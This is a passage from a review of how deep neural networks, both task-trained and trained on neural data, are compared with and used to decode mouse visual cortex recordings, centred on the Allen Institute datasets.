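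where *h* is the network's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a stored code belongs to the image it has just seen. The loss is small when *h* is near 1 for the right image and near 0 for the others.

On the Neuropixels data, contrastive networks scored higher than label-trained networks with the same architecture in all 26 comparisons that the study's score table allows. Giving the label-trained networks the same crops and recolourings didn't improve their scores. Not every task without category labels improves the match. Networks that learned to predict the distance of each point in a scene scored about the same as untrained ones.

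The evidence for contrastive training comes mostly from the Neuropixels data. On the calcium data, the contrastive network scores higher in 22 of the 26 comparisons, but often by little, and the four in which it scores lower all involve SimCLR. ResNet-50 scores 30.7% when trained with labels and 31.1% without them, which fits the near-tie that Conwell and colleagues found for that network on calcium recordings.

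The untrained network, which has four layers and random weights and takes small images as input, scores higher than both VGG16 at full resolution and MouseNet trained with labels. On the calcium data, it comes within about 3 points of the best network. Most of the score comes from small images and convolution, not from training.

### Why might contrastive training fit?

Nayebi and colleagues suggest that contrastive training produces general-purpose features, which would suit an animal that has to do many different things with a limited visual system. To test this, they used the first four layers of AlexNet as the visual system of a simulated rodent with a realistic body, which had to collect rewards in a maze. The visual layers were trained on ImageNet and then fixed, so only the part that chose movements learned the task. The rodent earned an average reward of 297 when the layers were trained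 contrastively and 262 when they were trained with labels.

That is a gain of 13%, and the standard errors over 600 episodes are only about 6. But the team trained each agent just twice, so these errors give little information about how much the result would vary between training runs.

They also trained networks on images from the maze. One that learned directly from the maze's rewards scored 462, compared with 412 for a contrastive network trained on the same images. But the reward-trained network did worse on other tasks, such as judging the position of objects or classifying textures, and it predicted mouse neurons less well. Skill in the maze evidently doesn't make a network match the mouse better. Performance across several tasks tracks the match more closely, which fits the team's hypothesis.

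The networks trained on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses better than those trained in a maze, even though running through a maze is closer to a mouse's life than looking at labelled photographs. The team suspects that the simulated images are not realistic enough. Even a result without this complication would show only that contrastive features are useful to a rodent-like body, since mice might acquire equally general features in some other way.

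### What does 90% mean?

Nayebi and colleagues report that their best models reach 90% of the inter-animal consistency, compared with 56% for the original VGG16. Dividing the models' scores by these fractions (0.413/0.90 and 0.260/0.5627) gives an inter-animal consistency of only about 0.46, measured as a noise-corrected correlation.

Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of the variance explained. The best network accounts for about 17% of a typical neuron's repeatable variation across photographs, and the other mice account for about 21%. A model can therefore reach 90% of the ceiling and still leave more than four-fifths of the repeatable variation unexplained. The untrained four-layer network reaches 71% of the ceiling, calculated the same way.

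The ceiling is low partly because there is little data. Consistency between mice was much higher on the images used for fitting than on the test images, and it rose steadily as the team included more images. More images would probably raise the network's score too, since its regression is also fitted on only 59. Recording more neurons would raise only the ceiling. The team extrapolated that the ceiling would then approach 1, in which case the same network would probably score well below 90% of it.

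The regression may also understate how alike mice are. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the contrastive AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Linear regression predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well. The copies were far more alike before each layer's nonlinear function than after it. The researchers tested a method that approximately undoes this function, fits a weighted sum and then reapplies the function. In Neuropixels recordings from 31 mice, this method also predicted neurons better than linear regression did.

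Thobani and colleagues also recommend predicting the network's units from the neurons. A network with many features that the mouse brain lacks can still score well in the usual direction, where units predict neurons, but it should score badly in reverse. Using both directions on the mouse data could distinguish competing networks more clearly, though a feature might look absent from the brain only because nobody recorded the right neurons.

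*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, including Nayebi, 2025) defends inter-animal consistency as the standard and counts the mouse visual cortex among the areas where models have largely reached it. The paper accepts that limited data make the ceiling a lower bound, and that a model may reach that ceiling because the dataset is too simple to prove the model wrong. That is a serious possibility here, because the dataset has only 118 photographs and random weights already reach 71%.

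## Do networks trained on neural recordings do better, and what part do the Allen data play?

The networks described so far learned from photographs, films or simulated mazes, and researchers compared them with neurons only afterwards. Data-driven networks, which train on the neural recordings themselves, now predict mouse visual responses well. The leading examples use recordings from other laboratories, because the Allen survey has too few images to train such a network from scratch. Researchers have found other uses for the Allen data, many of which involve decoding the picture from neural responses.

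### A shared core and a readout for each neuron

A data-driven network usually has two main parts. The core is a stack of convolutional layers that all the neurons share. The readout is a small set of weights for each neuron, which selects the features that drive the neuron and the part of the image it responds to. In the network that Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) describe in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, the readout for one neuron computes

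$$a = \sum_{c} w_c \sum_{x,y} w_x\, w_y\, h_c(x,y)$$

Here *h<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) is the core's output in channel *c* at position (*x*, *y*). The weights *w<sub>x</sub>* and *w<sub>y</sub>* are never negative and select a region of the image, and *w<sub>c</sub>* sets how much each channel contributes. Training adjusts the core and all the readouts together until the predictions are close to the recorded responses.

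Neural regression also fits weights for each neuron, but it keeps the network's features fixed, so researchers can get a usable score from 59 or 118 images. A data-driven network must learn the features from the neurons' responses too, which takes far more data.

### Why 118 images are too few

Du and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus made their own calcium recordings of 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice. Each mouse saw 32,440 to 52,868 image presentations in a session of two to three hours. The team reserved 500 images for testing and showed each up to ten times, which left 27,533 to 47,868 images per mouse for training.

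The Allen survey used 118 scenes, each shown 50 times, for a total of 5,900 presentations. Repeats help measure how reliable a neuron is, but a network learns much less from the fiftieth showing of a photograph than from a new one. Even 5,900 different photographs would have been a modest training set. An earlier dataset with about 5,000 training images yielded 0.44 on the measure where Du and colleagues report 0.73.

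The Allen survey's huge number of neurons may not make up for this, even though they would all help to train the same core. Du and colleagues found, to their surprise, that training on more neurons at once hardly improved predictions on their own data, while training on more images improved them a great deal. The Allen survey has tens of thousands of neurons but only 118 photographs.

Monkey datasets often have a better balance of images to neurons for this purpose. *Deep Spiking Neural Networks with High Representation Similarity Model Visual Pathways* (2023) compares networks with neural responses to the Allen scenes and with two macaque datasets. One macaque dataset has only 159 neurons but 2,100 face images, and the other has 3,200 synthetic images.

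### Two layers for V1

Du and colleagues kept only the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably to the test images. Their score is the fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE:

$$\text{FEVE} = 1 - \frac{E - \sigma^2}{V - \sigma^2}$$

*V* is the variance of a neuron's responses across all image presentations, σ² is the part of that variance due to noise between repeats of the same image, and *E* is the model's average squared error. For example, if *V* = 10, σ² = 6 and *E* = 7, the model explains 30% of the total variance but has a FEVE of 0.75, because most of its error is noise.

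The team then removed layers from the core to see how many it needed. They did the same with the baseline model from Sensorium, an earlier competition in predicting mouse neurons, trained on the new recordings:

| Convolutional layers | Du and colleagues' model | Sensorium model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

A model with linear filters and a single output nonlinearity reached 0.31, and a classical model that matches each neuron to a striped Gabor filter reached 0.21. The classical model therefore misses much of how V1 responds, but a network with two layers does nearly as well as one with four.

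The Sensorium model needs more layers because each of its neurons reads the core's output at a single point, and adding layers is the only way to take in more of the image. Du and colleagues let each neuron pool over a wider region, typically 10 to 25 degrees across, and found that this accounted for most of their advantage in shallow models. Some of the apparent benefit of depth in other mouse studies may likewise come from taking in larger patches of the image.

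The table also shows how much the data matter. The four-layer Sensorium model reached 0.68 on these recordings, not far below the team's own model and well above the 0.44 reported for the earlier dataset. The new recordings used more images, a better fluorescent protein and a correction for eye movements.

The "minimodels" of the title are two-layer networks that each predict a single neuron. Each keeps the 16 first-layer filters of the shared network but has a small second layer of its own, with 32 channels on average. The minimodels predicted the mouse neurons' responses as well as the shared network, which has 320 second-layer channels. The shared network apparently needs that many channels because different neurons use different features, even though each neuron uses only a few.

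Du and colleagues also compare the data-driven and task-driven approaches directly, but only in monkeys. Their two-layer network had a FEVE of 0.56 on 166 V1 neurons from two macaques. This is modestly better than the 0.50 of the best earlier model of those neurons, which used features from VGG19, a much larger network trained on ImageNet.

### A foundation model of the mouse visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network on films instead of photographs. A foundation model learns from a large and varied dataset and then needs little new data for each new use. The recordings came mostly from Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. Allen Institute scientists are among the co-authors, but the team did not use the Visual Coding dataset.

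The network has four modules. The first uses eye tracking to estimate what the film looked like from the mouse's position. The second takes in running speed and pupil size, which affect the visual cortex. The third, the core, combines convolutions over space and time with a recurrent part that carries information forward from earlier frames. The fourth, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity from the core's features at one location.

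The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural films, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The recordings covered the same six areas as the Allen survey. The team then froze the core and fitted only the other three modules to four new mice. As a control, they trained the whole network from scratch on each new mouse.

Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by an estimate of the correlation a perfect model could achieve. The control networks needed more than an hour of film to pass a median accuracy of 0.65 in every mouse, while the networks with the frozen core needed less than half an hour. For comparison, the three film clips in the Allen survey last three minutes in total.

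The harder test used stimuli unlike any in the training films: photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of moving dots. The frozen core helped with all of them. For the striped patches, it reached a median above 0.55 with 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to film. The control networks needed more than an hour to reach the same level.

The team also tested the simulated neurons' orientation tuning as a physiologist would test that of real neurons. Among the 11% of neurons most strongly tuned to orientation, the real and simulated preferences differed by a median of 4 degrees. The median difference was 7 degrees among all neurons that were at least moderately tuned, 43% of the total. Since the network never trained on the patterns used in this test, it must have learned something fairly general about these neurons.

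Task-driven networks matched higher areas poorly, but networks that Wang and colleagues trained on single recording sessions predicted LM, AL and RL about as well as V1. The low scores for RL elsewhere therefore probably don't mean that its responses are inherently unpredictable.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of the task-driven networks on the Allen data. The FEVE of 0.73 is a share of variance, while the 0.65 is a correlation, and the studies differ in their neurons, stimuli and corrections for noise. A fairer test would fit readouts from the frozen core to the Allen neurons and compare its predictions with those of the contrastive AlexNet on the same test images.

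### What prediction leaves unexplained

Even if a network trained on neural recordings predicted every neuron perfectly, it would not explain why the mouse has neurons like these, because the same training would also fit a cortex with quite different responses. A task-driven network offers a possible reason, for example that these features are useful for recognising objects or for many tasks at once. A good match between the network and the recordings gives that reason some support.

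Du and colleagues combined the two approaches in a small way. Their data-driven model worked well with a narrow first layer and a wide second one, so they trained two-layer networks of different widths to classify textures and ImageNet objects. These tasks also needed a wide second layer, but only 16 filters in the first. The shape of the V1 model may therefore reflect what visual tasks require, although other tasks could require the same shape.

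A network can also predict responses well without computing them the way the mouse does. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) compared the units in Wang and colleagues' network with neurons from the mouse retina and V1, using moving gratings and flowing patterns of dots and lines. The early layers contained a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus, which has no counterpart in the retina. The recurrent stage was the most like V1 in how it separated the stimuli. The network's final outputs were organised much like V1 neurons, but many of them responded only briefly, unlike the real cells.

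They call the network a "partial digital twin". This limitation matters little for simulated experiments on its outputs, but it is a good reason not to treat the inner layers as a map of the mouse's visual pathway.

### From neurons back to pictures

Decoding is the reverse of prediction and means inferring what the animal saw from its neurons' activity. The 118 scenes suit decoding better than prediction, because a decoder can learn from some showings of a photograph and be tested on others.

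Mao, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding*, trained decoders on 50 of the 58 Allen Neuropixels sessions and adapted them to the rest. Their method hides about half of the time steps in a recording and trains the network both to fill in the missing spike counts and to identify the stimulus. In the four test sessions that included scenes, the best version identified which photograph was shown 95% of the time, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. A simple network trained on each session alone was correct 83% of the time.

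Decoders do well even though the best task-driven network explains only about 17% of a typical neuron's repeatable variation. A decoder pools many neurons and only has to choose among 118 photographs already used in its training, so weak and partly unexplained signals are enough.

Photographs left out of the decoder's training are much harder to decode. In *Can neurons speak?*, Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns spikes into sentences. It converts neural activity into the code that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, would produce for the picture the mouse saw. A language model then describes the picture from that code. The team used 16 Allen Neuropixels sessions and held 18 of the 118 photographs out of training.

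They scored each sentence by its similarity in meaning to a caption of the true photograph. The average was 0.282, against 0.222 when they paired the sentences with the wrong photographs. The difference is statistically significant but small. In one success, the system described a tiger in tall grass as "a tiger walking through the grass".

The results for film also look weaker when compared with random captions instead of random words. For a held-out stretch in the middle of a film, the sentences scored 0.367, while strings of random words scored 0.020. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues elsewhere put the score of a random caption at about 0.28. When they trained on the first 200 frames and tested on the other 700, the score was 0.170, lower than that of a random caption.

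Researchers can also use decoders to compare brain areas. Chen, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding dynamic visual scenes across the brain hierarchy*, reconstructed film frames pixel by pixel from Neuropixels recordings in 13 areas. The reconstructions from V1 were the best, and those from the hippocampus were much worse, even with equal numbers of cells.

The largest decoding study on the calcium data is *Multi-session, multi-task neural decoding from distinct cell-types and brain regions* (Azabou, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Its network, POYO+, was trained on 1,335 sessions to do 12 tasks at once, including identifying the photograph shown and estimating the mouse's running speed. The team then adapted it to 30 sessions from new animals, where it identified which of eight directions a grating was drifting in 56% of the time, against 43% for simple networks trained on one session each.

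A version trained only on V1 reached 54% across the same sessions, nearly matching the version trained on every area. On the four test sessions from AL, it did as well as a version trained on AL. This fits the earlier finding that the areas differ only slightly in which network layers they match. The evidence is indirect, though, because Azabou and colleagues fitted a new code for every neuron in the new sessions.

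### How the neurons are organised

RSA arranges images by the responses they produce, whereas an encoding manifold arranges neurons, placing two close together if they respond similarly over time to the same stimuli. In *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026) built an encoding manifold for each of the six cortical areas from the Neuropixels responses to gratings. In all six, the neurons form a continuum, unlike those in the mouse retina, which form separate clusters that correspond to known cell types.

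The team then marked which neurons preferred the natural scenes. Those neurons tended to prefer either very fine or very coarse gratings, while neurons that preferred gratings to scenes favoured intermediate widths. This pattern held in every area. Responses to gratings and scenes are therefore somewhat related, even though the Allen team had found that whether a neuron responded to one did not help predict whether it responded to the other. Neurons in layer 6 tended to prefer gratings, while those in the other layers tended to prefer scenes.

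Some of the same researchers used encoding manifolds to criticise RSA. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits. They gave one network in each pair a penalty that pushed its units to specialise in single digits. The specialised networks were organised very differently inside and performed worse on blurred images. But their average RSA score against the ordinary networks was 0.961, nearly the same as the 0.958 that ordinary networks scored against one another.

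They found the same problem in Allen recordings from five areas. A sample of neurons spread across the whole manifold and a sample from a few tight neighbourhoods both scored near the maximum on RSA when compared with the full population.

RSA discards the identity of individual neurons by design, which limits what a high score means but isn't a flaw in the calculation. This limit matters less for the mouse because most networks' RSA scores there are well below the ceiling, and a network with a low score still fails to arrange the images as the mouse does.

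### Who uses the data, and at what cost?

De Vries and colleagues counted 104 papers and preprints that had reused the two Visual Coding datasets by the end of 2022, with first authors at 50 institutions. They sort the uses into discoveries about the brain, tests of models and algorithms, and comparisons with other laboratories' experiments. Network comparisons are a small part of these uses. At least three papers used the recordings from the hippocampus, although the institute had not designed the survey to study that region.

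Outside checks have also found weaknesses in how laboratories process such data. One group ran six programs for sorting spikes into units on a single Allen session. More than 1,000 units were each found by only one program, and only 73 were found by five or more. Simulated recordings suggested that most of the units found by only one program were false. The results of a study that compares networks with spikes therefore depend on how strictly it filters the units.

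Sharing data on this scale is expensive. A single Neuropixels session produces about 1.2 terabytes of raw data, and the surveys needed a large team of scientists, engineers and managers that few university laboratories could assemble. Users told de Vries and colleagues about slow downloads, unclear processing steps and a change of file format that broke older software. The institute also regrets not giving the datasets permanent identifiers from the start, because these would have made reuse easier to track.

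Several users asked for different visual stimuli. The institute's OpenScope programme lets outside scientists propose experiments for its staff to run. A proposal could be one way to get recordings of responses to thousands of photographs instead of 118.
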